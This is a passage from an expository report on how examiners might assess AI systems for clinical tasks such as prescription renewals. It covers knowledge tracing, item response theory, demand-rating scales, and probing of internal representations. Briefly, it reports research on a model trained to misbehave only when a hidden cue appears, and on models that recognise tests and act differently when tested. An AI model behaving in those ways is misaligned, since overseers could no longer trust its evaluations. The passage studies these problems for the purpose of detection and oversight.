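$$L_{\text{next}} = L_{\text{new}} + (1-L_{\text{new}})\,T,$$

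where *L*<sub>new</sub> is whichever of the two estimates applies. The standard version ignores forgetting. The predicted chance that the next answer is right is *L*(1 − *S*) + (1 − *L*)*G*.

### Confident but unreliable

Before the first question, the chance that the student has mastered the skill and will answer correctly is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The chance that they haven't mastered it and will guess correctly is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. After one right answer, the estimated chance of mastery is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66.

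| Right answers in a row | Estimated mastery | Predicted chance that the next answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.975 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.994 | 0.90 |

The student passes after three answers, although the program's estimates imply that they will get about one in eight of the next questions wrong. The 0.975 is the estimated probability that the student is in the mastered state. How reliably they answer depends mostly on the slip rate, so they would still be wrong one time in ten even if mastery were certain.

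This hardly matters in a classroom, where a slip loses the student one mark and another exercise will come along, but it matters a great deal for the renewal system in the earlier example, which had to be wrong less than once in 2,000 cases. If that system's slip rate were 10%, it would be 200 times too high, and raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9999 would not help.

Three answers are enough for the tutoring program only because it assumes a slip rate, usually taken from other pupils' records. A board would have to establish the AI system's own slip rate, which requires as many error-free answers as a test with random questions, so knowledge tracing would not reduce the number of answers the board needs.

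### How much the threshold matters

A threshold can let a student through too early or keep them practising too long. In the example, a student without mastery has a 0.8% chance of guessing three answers correctly in a row and passing. A student with mastery has a 73% chance of passing after three questions, but must answer at least five if they slip on any of those three.

Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?*, cite research in which up to 58% of the practice in a poorly tuned system was unnecessary. They also describe mastery thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9 in other systems, and a simulation in which the best threshold ranged from 0.9 to 0.97 depending on the skill. The best threshold was the one that gave the smallest gap between when a simulated pupil mastered the skill and when the program detected it.

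Their own study used records from Rori, a maths tutor that pupils in several African countries use through WhatsApp. Each lesson has ten questions on one skill, and the researchers compared the estimate of mastery at the end of one lesson with results in the next. Pupils whose estimate was 0.98 or higher got 83% of the next lesson's answers right, compared with 69% for those between 0.95 and 0.98. After the researchers allowed for differences between pupils and between problems, the gap shrank to about four percentage points. Rori didn't hold pupils back until they reached a threshold, so the study can't show how much pupils would gain from a stricter threshold. The results are still some evidence that 0.95 can be too low when the next lesson builds on the last.

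Small changes to the threshold often make no difference, because each answer changes the estimate by a large amount. In the worked example, any threshold from 0.90 to 0.97 requires three right answers, and 0.98 or 0.99 requires four. The guess rate matters more. If it were 0.1 instead of 0.2, two right answers would reach 0.95, and if it were 0.3, the student would need four. *Investigating Knowledge Tracing Models using Simulated Students* (2021) notes that researchers have mostly fitted these methods to large existing data sets, and have done comparatively little to test how well they work for deciding when to stop after a few answers.

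### Different parameters, same learning curve

The guess rate is unfortunately hard to pin down. Suppose that a class follows the model exactly. The share of pupils who answer correctly after *n* earlier questions is

$$(1-S) - (1-S-G)(1-L_0)(1-T)^n.$$

Guessing and initial mastery affect this curve only through the product (1 − *S* − *G*)(1 − *L*<sub>0</sub>). With a slip rate of 0.1, this product is 0.49 both for the values in the example and for a guess rate of 0.4 with initial mastery of 0.02. Both sets of values therefore predict the same average results for every question. But after three right answers and no learning, the estimated probability of mastery is 0.975 with the example's values and 0.19 with the alternative.

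Joseph Beck and Kai-min Chang pointed out this problem in 2007. Ten years later, Shayan Doroudi and Emma Brunskill argued that it comes from looking only at averages, and that whole sequences of answers usually identify the parameters. In the example, 22% of pupils would get their first three answers right under the original values, compared with 8% under the alternative. With enough pupils, researchers could tell the two sets of values apart.

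Even then, a fitted model can contradict the ordinary meaning of "mastery", for example if it implies that pupils in the mastered state answer wrongly more often than rightly. Zhang and colleagues guard against this by keeping the guess and slip rates between 0.01 and 0.3. Those limits are sensible for a maths tutor, but a slip rate of at least 0.01 caps predicted accuracy at 99%, however well the pupil does.

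The standard version also gives every pupil the same parameters. Abdelrahman and colleagues explain that this may underestimate above-average pupils and overestimate below-average ones. Later versions fit some parameters to the individual, which is harder to do for an AI system because it isn't obvious which other systems should supply the starting values. An initial mastery of 0.3 might mean that 30% of a class already know the skill, but the share of language models that know it is a much less useful starting value.

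### Better predictions from a network

Deep knowledge tracing, which Chris Piech and colleagues introduced in 2015, replaces the four parameters with a neural network. The network processes the questions and answers in order, updates a list of internal numbers after each one, and predicts the next answer. It can learn patterns that the standard method misses, such as progress in fractions that helps with algebra, and it outperformed older methods on several data sets.

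Unlike the older method, the network doesn't separate mastery from slips and guesses. If it predicts a 90% chance of a right answer, nobody can tell from that figure whether the pupil knows the skill but sometimes slips, or knows it only in part. *A Systematic Review of Knowledge Tracing and Large Language Models in Education* (Cho, AlMamlook and Gharaibeh, 2024) concludes that no current method excels at both prediction and interpretability. Rori uses the older method partly because teachers can understand its estimates.

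Researchers have also tried using language models for knowledge tracing. In Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues' *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025), a deep knowledge tracing network predicted pupils' next answers better than a language model did, even after the researchers trained the language model for the task. Such studies test how well AI models assess pupils, so a board can learn little from them about assessing the models' own understanding.

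### When the learner is an AI model

Abdelrahman and colleagues point out that the "student" in knowledge tracing could be an artificial agent. The formulas would produce mastery estimates for an AI model, but their assumptions fit such a model poorly.

A model's weights don't change between updates, so the learning rate is zero for a system that handles each request afresh. This removes the main reason for tracing answers in order. Suppose a pupil gives three wrong answers and then three right ones. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the example's other values, the estimate ends at 0.95, because the pupil seems to have learned the skill along the way. If right and wrong answers alternate, starting with a right answer, the estimate ends at about 0.30. With no learning, both sequences give 0.07, because only the number of right answers counts.

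In the example, the method chooses between two success rates, 90% with mastery and 20% without, and a system that is right 70% of the time fits neither. Each right answer multiplies the odds of mastery by 4.5 and each wrong answer divides them by 8, so the estimated probability of mastery will drift towards 100% for any system that is right more than about 58% of the time. After 70 right answers out of 100, the method would put that probability close to 100% and predict 90% accuracy on the next question. The observed success rate, 70%, is a better prediction.

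An update to the weights can remove a skill as well as add one. Some later versions of knowledge tracing include a chance of forgetting, but a rate learned from pupils' gradual forgetting is little help in predicting what such an update will do.

The formulas also assume that, once we know whether the learner has mastered the skill, one answer gives no further information about the next. Wording can break this assumption. Google's Gemma model did well or badly on the same short program depending on what the researchers named the program's inputs. If a system always gets three questions in the same style all right or all wrong, three right answers are no more evidence of mastery than one, and the estimate should be 0.66 instead of 0.975.

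Errors may also cluster by type of case. Suppose a renewal system catches every dangerous pair when a patient's record uses generic drug names and misses every pair when it uses brand names. If a tenth of records use brand names, the system's results look like those of a learner who has mastered the skill and slips 10% of the time. Knowledge tracing would predict 90% accuracy on the next record with brand names, even though the system is certain to fail on it.

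Cognitive diagnosis offers a partial remedy. Examiners make a table, called a Q-matrix, of the skills each question requires, then estimate whether the test-taker has mastered each skill. Recognising brand names could be one skill and knowing what CYP3A4 does another. This would expose the imaginary system's weakness, but only if the table included brand-name recognition. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) write in the supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that researchers have hardly applied these methods to AI.

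### Item response theory

Researchers who treat AI models as test-takers have made more use of item response theory. Knowledge tracing follows how a learner changes, whereas *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* describes this other tradition as modelling how a question's difficulty interacts with a student's ability. That suits a system whose weights are fixed. If *θ* is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, a common version gives the chance of a right answer as

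$$P = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

Here *c* is the chance of success with no ability, and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. In the simplest version, *a* is 1 and *c* is 0. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty then has a 50% chance of success. An ability two units above the difficulty gives an 88% chance, and meeting the 99.95% bar takes an ability 7.6 units above it.

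Researchers estimate abilities and difficulties together from a table of who got which questions right. Zhou and colleagues survey several applications of the theory to language models. Fang and colleagues took the difficulties from human results on an established test and used them to score models. Zhuang and colleagues estimated difficulties from the models' own results and chose each next question to be as informative as possible. Two other groups used the theory to select small subsets of benchmarks that could predict a model's score on the full benchmark.

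Standard item response theory estimates a question's difficulty from answers to it, so it can't predict success on a question nobody has answered yet. The estimates also depend on who took the test, which is a serious problem when the test-takers change every few months. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with two studies that used a related method, factor analysis, to look for the abilities underlying models' benchmark scores. One found three abilities and the other found one, probably because they used different models.

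### Rating what a question demands

Zhou and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of the same paper, avoid both difficulties by rating each question before any model answers it. They choose a set of basic abilities in advance instead of extracting them from test results (*ADELE technical blog*).

They use 18 scales. Eleven cover thinking skills such as logical reasoning, identifying relevant information and recognising the limits of one's knowledge, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. A separate number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

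Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5+, which covers everything from 5 upwards. The levels of the knowledge scales correspond roughly to primary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people could answer a question one level higher. One medical question gets a 5 for applied science (which includes medicine), a 4 for natural science, a 3 for logical reasoning and a 0 for understanding other minds.

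GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, did the rating, with a written guide and three sample questions for each level. It rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings correlated with the agreed ratings of five people at between 0.75 and 0.94, depending on the scale, which is much better agreement than the pharmacy staff managed with Bloom's levels. (The measures differ, and the five people discussed their ratings to reach a consensus.)

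To find a model's ability on one scale, the researchers keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher. They work out the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve shows it succeeding half the time. For natural science, Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3. It got 62% of those questions right. Repeating the hardest ones 500 times would lower its score to below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level wouldn't change.

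This fixes a real weakness of benchmark scores, but a board could easily misread the result. A model with an ability of 4 fails half the questions at level 4, so it can't be trusted with them. On the simplest curve from item response theory, an ability of 4.3 gives a success rate of 96% at level 1 and 98.7% even at level 0. Steeper curves would give higher success rates on easy questions, but a licence would have to rest on the success rate for the job's own cases, which the ability score doesn't measure.

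### Predicting one new answer

The ratings are more useful if they help predict whether a model will get a particular question right. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models, using only the 18 ratings and the guessing figure as input. They judged the predictors partly by AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong, where random guessing scores 0.5. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual success rates.

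The comparison in the last column is a language model that they trained to make the same predictions from the text of each question.

| Questions to predict | Ratings: AUROC | Ratings: calibration error | Trained language model: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks in the training data | 0.84 | 1.1 points | 0.84 |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 2.2 points | 0.79 |
| From whole benchmarks left out | 0.75 | 3.7 points | 0.69 |

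These averages give more weight to the more accurate models. The ratings did about as well as the language model on familiar tasks and better on new ones, which is impressive for 19 numbers that a person can read. Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes the result as about 88% accuracy on new tasks, but that figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar ones. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, the AUROC on new benchmarks was only 0.71. The researchers think this is partly because the benchmarks had too few questions hard enough for the best models to get wrong.

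A clinic could use such a predictor to decide which requests to send to a doctor. It would help with a system that fails fairly often, but much less with one that must err less than once in 2,000 cases, because an average calibration error of 1.1 percentage points is more than 20 times that rate. Dangerous requests may also look easy. For example, one from a patient who has just started an antifungal could get almost the same ratings as a routine one.

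Some of the predictive power has little to do with understanding. In their 2026 supplement, Zhou and colleagues report that a predictor using only unusualness, length and guessability reached an AUROC of 0.74 on familiar tasks but only 0.64 on new benchmarks. So a model's success depends quite heavily on whether a question resembles its training data, how much work it involves and whether it is multiple choice.

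They also tried a formula that needs no training. For each scale *i*, it takes the model's ability *a*<sub>i</sub> minus the question's demand *d*<sub>i</sub>, turns the difference into a probability with the simplest curve above, and combines the results:

$$\text{prediction} = \left(\frac{1}{19}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{18}\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_i-d_i)}}\right)^{r} + g^{\,r}\right]\right)^{1/r},$$

where *g* is the chance of guessing correctly. Setting *r* to 1 gives an ordinary average, and lower values give more weight to the model's weakest abilities. The best setting they tried, 0.25, reached an AUROC of 0.76. The same formula with ratings on Bloom's levels managed 0.70, so several scales predicted success better than one ladder.

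Even at that setting, the formula can overrate a model that is weak on one essential demand. Suppose nobody can guess the answer to a question, and a model has a 99% chance of meeting each of the 18 demands. The formula predicts an 80% chance of success. If the model's chance of meeting one demand is instead 1%, the prediction drops only to 68%, although the model will almost certainly fail if that demand is essential.

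### What later work has found

*Scales++* (2025) uses the ratings to choose smaller sets of test questions, so evaluation takes less compute. Microsoft reports that the scales also help explain why studies disagree about whether language models can reason. The same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another because the second is much more demanding.

*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, extends the comparison to 21 models and finds steady improvement. At least one model has now passed level 5 in every group of abilities. The analysis leaves out some important models, including Claude, and no question is rated above 5. Scores beyond that level are therefore extrapolations from questions that are mostly easy for the strongest models.

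According to the analysis, the method also has a problem with models that are much better at some things than others. Suppose a model has an ability of 6 in formal science, which includes mathematics, and 1 in natural science. It fails a question that demands level 4 in formal science and level 3 in natural science, almost certainly because it lacks the natural science. The method counts this as a failure in formal science, where the demand is higher, and leaves it out of the estimate for natural science, even though it is evidence of weakness there. As a result, the profile understates the model's ability in its stronger area.

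Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that two very similar phrasings of a question will usually get the same ratings, even if a model answers one correctly and the other incorrectly. A predictor that uses only the ratings must then give both phrasings the same chance of success, and adding harder questions won't solve this problem.

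## Looking for the concept inside the network

When a system answers one phrasing of a question correctly and another incorrectly, it might lack the information it needs for the second phrasing, or it might have the information and not use it. Researchers often can't tell which from the answers alone, so they look for the concept in the network's internal activity, most often with a probe.

### Building a probe

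In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) built probes for a job close to checking prescription renewals. They collected 400 short case descriptions, and doctors judged that 144 of them contained a hazard, such as a drug interaction or an overdose. The researchers ran every case through Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model from Alibaba, and recorded the activity at each of its 28 layers. They averaged each layer's activity over all the words of the case, which gave one list of 3,584 numbers per layer for each case.

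A linear probe multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{hazard}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}},$$

where *h* is the list of activity, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. Fitting the probe means choosing *w* and *b* so that the probability comes out high for the hazards and low for the other cases. The language model itself stays as it was.

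With 3,584 weights and 400 cases, a linear probe can nearly always separate the two groups perfectly, even when the labels are random, so a good fit proves nothing by itself. Basu and colleagues therefore fitted each probe on four fifths of the cases and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating the process so that each fifth served once as the test set. At the best layer, the AUROC was 0.98, which means the probe had a 98% chance of rating a randomly chosen hazard above a randomly chosen harmless case.

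A high score on held-out cases shows that the information is there and that a simple calculation can read it out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a low score doesn't show that the information is absent, because a more flexible probe might have found it.

Finding that the information is present in the network shows little, though, because the text lists the patient's medicines, and whatever a pharmacist could work out from them is in some sense present before the network processes it. A linear probe is informative because it can only weight and add the network's activations. If that is enough to pick out the dangerous cases, the network may have already done most of the processing needed to identify them.

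### The probe may learn the task itself

The other possibility is that the probe learned the task itself. Given enough labelled examples, a flexible probe can do this using the network's activity only to recognise the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. They fitted probes to ELMo, an early language model, to read off each word's part of speech from 45 categories. Then they made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random category, which it kept wherever it appeared. ELMo can't represent these invented categories, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which category each word was given.

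Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| The same with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

All three probes look equally good on the real task. But the second can memorise arbitrary categories almost as well as it learns real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The choice of measure can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

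*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same category, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's category. This is a fair criticism of selectivity as a general measure, because a probe for drug interactions might score well through a shortcut unrelated to memorising words.

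Researchers can instead design the control around the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to a right answer when transplanted. Early states worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and fitted control probes to the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

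The clinical probes could also use a shortcut. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazards for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A classifier that only distinguished invented cases from real ones would reach an AUROC of 0.83. The probe also reached 0.96 at the earliest layer, where the network has barely begun to process the text. So some of its success probably comes from vocabulary or writing style, and a score on the doctor's cases alone would be more convincing.

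### The network may not use what the probe finds

A network can carry information that none of its later steps use. The obvious test is to remove the information and see whether the output changes. A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activity, and this formula removes whatever lies along it:

$$h' = h - \frac{h\cdot w}{w\cdot w}\,w.$$

Suppose each list has only two numbers, with *w* = (0.6, 0.8) and *h* = (2, 1). Then *h*·*w* is 2 and *w*·*w* is 1, so the formula subtracts (1.2, 1.6) from *h* and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The weighted sum for this new list is 0. It would be 0 for any other list after the same subtraction, so the probe can no longer distinguish cases. A new probe might still detect the concept along another direction, so researchers repeat the process until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common answer.

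In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this to BERT, a Google language model that predicts words. In their main test, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its normal accuracy was about 94%. As a control, they also removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After erasing the property | After erasing random directions |
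|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 categories) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Whether a word starts a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe identified phrase starts correctly 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer, but erasing this information did not reduce the model's accuracy. Erasing part of speech reduced it a lot. When the researchers supplied the part of speech again and retrained the last step, accuracy recovered to 97%, so the loss of that information had caused the drop.

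The largest drop, for grammatical relations, is probably the least informative, because erasing them removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and erasing that many at random did nearly as much damage. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues studied, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much erasure hurt performance, although six is a small sample for measuring a correlation.

An unchanged output doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the information. Barez and colleagues note that the network may hold a second copy of it or reach the same answer by another route. The effect of erasing information also depends on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, erasing information about where phrases start did lower accuracy, though only from 57.7% to 56.9%.

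Researchers can also alter the information instead of erasing it. Suppose that patient 1 takes a dangerous pair of drugs and patient 2 doesn't. The researcher runs the network on patient 2, but sets the activity along the probe's direction to the level it had for patient 1:

$$h_2' = h_2 + \frac{(h_1-h_2)\cdot w}{w\cdot w}\,w.$$

If the network now warns about patient 2, the information along that direction was enough to produce a warning. Editing Othello-GPT's record of the board was the same kind of test.

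Even a successful edit can mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) explains a problem that Makelov and colleagues discovered. A network with two numbers is enough to illustrate it. The first number is 1 for dangerous pairs and 0 otherwise, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second would trigger a warning if it rose, but it stays at 0 in normal use. Reading along the direction (1, 1) therefore identifies danger perfectly, because the second number adds 0. Patching along that direction changes patient 2's activity from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The rise in the second number makes the network give a warning, through a route it never uses without the patch.

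Researchers can guard against this by using replacement values that occur naturally, making random edits of the same size for comparison, and looking for other pathways. A board that receives a claim about how a system works should ask whether the developer took these steps.

### The representation may not hold up in new contexts

A network might represent a danger and use that representation in every case studied, yet still fail on other cases. For example, a direction that responds to drug interactions in tidy medication lists may not respond when a patient mentions "something for my toenail".

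Barez and colleagues describe an encouraging result from a model trained to misbehave only when a certain cue appeared. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a probe from text in which an assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. They subtracted the average activity for "no" from the average for "yes" and used the difference as the probe's direction. None of this text contained the cue or the misbehaviour, yet the probe detected inputs that would trigger the misbehaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues explain the high score by saying that the cue changed the model's activity so much that many directions would have detected it. A misconception that a model acquires in ordinary training might be much less conspicuous.

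Retraining a network also shifts the directions that represent concepts, so a probe fitted to one version works less well on another. A developer who updates a renewal system therefore has to fit and test its probes again.

### Concept activation vectors

Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018, mainly for networks that classify images. To test whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras, a researcher collects striped pictures and random pictures, then fits a linear probe to distinguish the network's activity on the two sets. The concept activation vector, *v*, points towards the activity for striped pictures.

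The method then goes a step beyond an ordinary probe. For each zebra picture, it measures how the network's score for "zebra", *s*, would respond to a small push along the vector:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \nabla s(h)\cdot v.$$

The result is the share of zebra pictures for which the sensitivity is positive. The researcher repeats the procedure with random pictures in place of the striped ones, to see what share would arise by chance.

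In a renewal system, *s* could be the score for "send to a doctor" and *v* the direction for enzyme blocking. A share close to 100% would be a good sign, because it would mean that slightly more activity for enzyme blocking makes a referral more likely. But it wouldn't show that enzyme blocking caused any particular referral. The vector also has the probe's weaknesses. If most of the striped things are animals photographed outdoors, the vector may partly represent grass.

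### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and concept activation vectors need labelled examples, so they find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a separate small network that learns to rewrite each list of activity as a mixture of a few directions from a large dictionary. In Lamsiyah and colleagues' notation, the reconstruction and the quantity that training makes as small as possible are

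$$\hat{h} = b + Dz, \qquad \lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z).$$

Each column of *D* is a direction, and *z* contains the amount of each direction to use. The first term of the loss penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many directions at once, and *λ* sets how heavily. A person or another model then labels each direction based on the texts that activate it most. The Golden Gate Bridge feature came from a sparse autoencoder.

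The labels need checking. A direction labelled "blocks CYP3A4" might not activate for posaconazole because a separate direction for posaconazole already covers that fact. The network would then appear to lack the fact. The results also depend heavily on the settings. In one artificial test with 128 known directions, the method recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. Some common scores for how interpretable the directions are come out about as high for untrained networks with random weights as for trained ones.

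Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether these directions make better probes. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling front-page headlines from others, mainly with Google's Gemma-2-9B. For each task they chose the best of five ordinary methods on validation data, then repeated the choice with sparse-autoencoder probes added to the options. With plenty of balanced training data, the sparse-autoencoder probes were chosen for 14 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered average performance on the final test. Adding them also didn't help on average when examples were scarce or one answer was much more common than the other. When some labels were wrong, the sparse-autoencoder probes did no better than an ordinary linear probe.

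The researchers also tested probes on eight tasks using data unlike the training data, for example in a different language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The sparse-autoencoder probes often did worse than an ordinary linear probe. One was meant to detect whether a sentence mentioned a living room, but one of its eight directions responded to scientific equipment. Keeping only the most relevant direction improved its AUROC on the new data by 0.024. Pruning doesn't always help, though, because the probe for recognising politicians needed all eight directions.

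Later studies disagree. Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 of them and trace part of the conflict to what the studies compared. For example, the apparent advantage of sparse autoencoders in classification shrinks when researchers compare them with a better ordinary probe. In a test of controlling which language a model writes in, an ordinary direction scored 84.5 and a sparse-autoencoder direction 42.3, although the two acted on different layers. A simple probe is therefore usually better for a concept that a board can already name. A sparse autoencoder is more useful for exploring, since it might reveal a shortcut nobody suspected.

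### Representing harm without acting on it

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a 2025 paper, reports that chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests represent "this is harmful" and "I should refuse" along different directions. A model could comply with a request it represents as harmful, or refuse one it represents as harmless. Further training that made models accept harmful requests had little effect on how they represented harm.

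To separate the two directions, the researchers asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. For harmless requests, adding activity along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

The first result is more convincing, because a direction that only promoted refusal should not produce "Certainly". The second is harder to interpret. The researchers summarised their work on LessWrong in *llms encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, and when a reader questioned this result there, the researchers replied that the refusal direction mostly encodes the words models use to refuse. "No" may be one of those words, so an unchanged "No" doesn't show that the judgement of harm stayed the same. The summary also reports that the harmfulness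 direction varies between categories of risk, so a probe fitted to one category might miss another.

The clinical study found a similar gap between representing and acting. The best probe classified 96% of the held-out cases correctly. The model's own replies caught 65 of the 144 hazards and raised 40 false alarms, so about 70% of them were correct. Basu and colleagues put the gap at 53 percentage points, but they subtracted a detection rate from an AUROC, which measures something different. A better method of reading the replies raised the number of hazards caught to 105. The probe also had a shortcut available, so the true gap is probably much smaller than 53 points, though 39 missed hazards is still a lot.

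Finding the information didn't give the researchers a reliable way to correct the errors. They computed the average difference in activity between hazards the model had caught and hazards it had missed, and added it to the model's activity as it wrote its replies. At the standard strength, this fixed five misses and spoiled five correct detections. At ten times that strength, it fixed 19 of 79 misses and spoiled four of 65 correct detections. A sparse autoencoder identified 3,695 directions associated with hazards, but forcing the top 20 to high values changed no verdicts. The researchers had trained the autoencoder on only these 400 cases, so this is weak evidence about better ones. They suggest using a probe as a separate monitor that sends suspicious cases to a person.

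### Prediction, veto and permission

Some philosophers think we can tell understanding from retrieval only by examining a system's internals. Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. LOOK-UP works the same way on a very small scale. Blockhead's behaviour could match a person's, but few people would say that it understands anything. Beckmann and Queloz use this kind of contrast to argue for looking inside language models.

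Leyton-Brown and Shoham take the opposite view, that behaviour settles whether a system understands a concept and internals add nothing. Blockhead is a weaker objection to this view than it might seem. A table of every combination of nine drugs from Utah's list would need more than 260 trillion entries, so a system that does well on combinations drawn at random almost certainly isn't looking up whole combinations. It might still be looking up pairs, of which there are only about 14,000. It would then fail on a new drug, but an examiner can discover this by asking about one.

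Behavioural tests can also reveal a lot about a system's internal model. Chen and colleagues mention a network trained on taxi routes that predicted routes well, but the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets. The researchers discovered this from sequences of predictions, without examining the network's internals.

Their view works less well when the examiner doesn't know which questions to ask. The same is true when a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, since its scores are then weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, however many questions the examiner asks. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that some models do recognise tests.

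A middle view is that internal evidence can support a prediction about untested cases, or be reason enough to refuse an AI system permission to act, but isn't enough on its own to justify granting permission. This fits *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), which proposes judging interpretability research by the concrete decisions it makes possible.

Predicting a system's mistakes is the least controversial use of evidence from inside the network. Suppose that erasing a direction for enzyme blocking stops a system from warning about taking simvastatin with antifungals. With the direction intact, the system will probably still miss interactions involving any drug that blocks the enzyme but doesn't activate the direction. An examiner can run every drug on the list through the network, find those that don't activate it and write questions about them. The prediction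 may be wrong, perhaps because the system has memorised some pairs separately, but then the examiner will have wasted only a few questions.

A veto can apply to a single request. In the earlier example, a system made four errors in 10,000 renewals, and each error cost $10,000. Suppose a probe catches 90% of the errors but also stops 2% of the correct renewals, and each renewal it stops goes to a doctor for $5. The expected cost drops from $40,000 to about $5,000. Even a probe that caught half the errors and stopped 10% of the correct renewals would cut it to about $25,000. The probe doesn't have to be very good, because a false alarm costs only $5. It also doesn't matter whether the network uses the information that the probe reads.

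Vetoing a whole system takes more care. Failing to find a concept is a poor reason to refuse a licence, since the network may represent it in a form the probe can't detect. A board has better grounds to refuse if it finds evidence of a bad mechanism, even when the exam scores are excellent. For example, altering the direction for a patient's writing style might change which renewals the system approves. Testing for this requires the developer's cooperation when outsiders can't see the model's internal activity, as is often the case with commercial models.

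Granting permission on internal evidence alone is much harder to defend. A probe that is right 96% of the time is wrong about once in 27 cases, and the limit in the example was one error in 2,000. Barez and colleagues list judging a system's safety from probe results as an inappropriate use of probes.

Even with more accurate probes, examiners would still need behavioural evidence to check how many errors the probes catch. If a probe catches 30 errors in a row, the zero-failure formula puts its miss rate below about 10%. A system that errs once in 2,500 renewals needs about 75,000 renewals to produce those 30 errors. Examiners could save time by inventing dangerous cases, but then the probe might learn to recognise invented cases, as the clinical probe may have done.

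## Evidence that model competence is uneven

Every exam and every check on a probe covers only a sample of cases. Examiners accept this for people because someone who answers a few well-chosen questions correctly can usually handle the rest. That is doubtful for language models, because a model may define a concept correctly and then fail to apply it, or complete a task on one attempt and fail on the next. The best models of late 2026 fail far less often than those in the early studies, but it is still hard to predict where they will fail.

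### Why short exams work on people

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why examiners can learn so much about a person from so few questions. People could misunderstand a concept in countless ways, but they do so in only a few, and consistently. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question can expose the mistake.

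To make this exact, let *X* be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation *f* labels each string valid (1) or invalid (0), and exactly one interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. Let *F*<sub>h</sub> be the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions *S* from *X* such that

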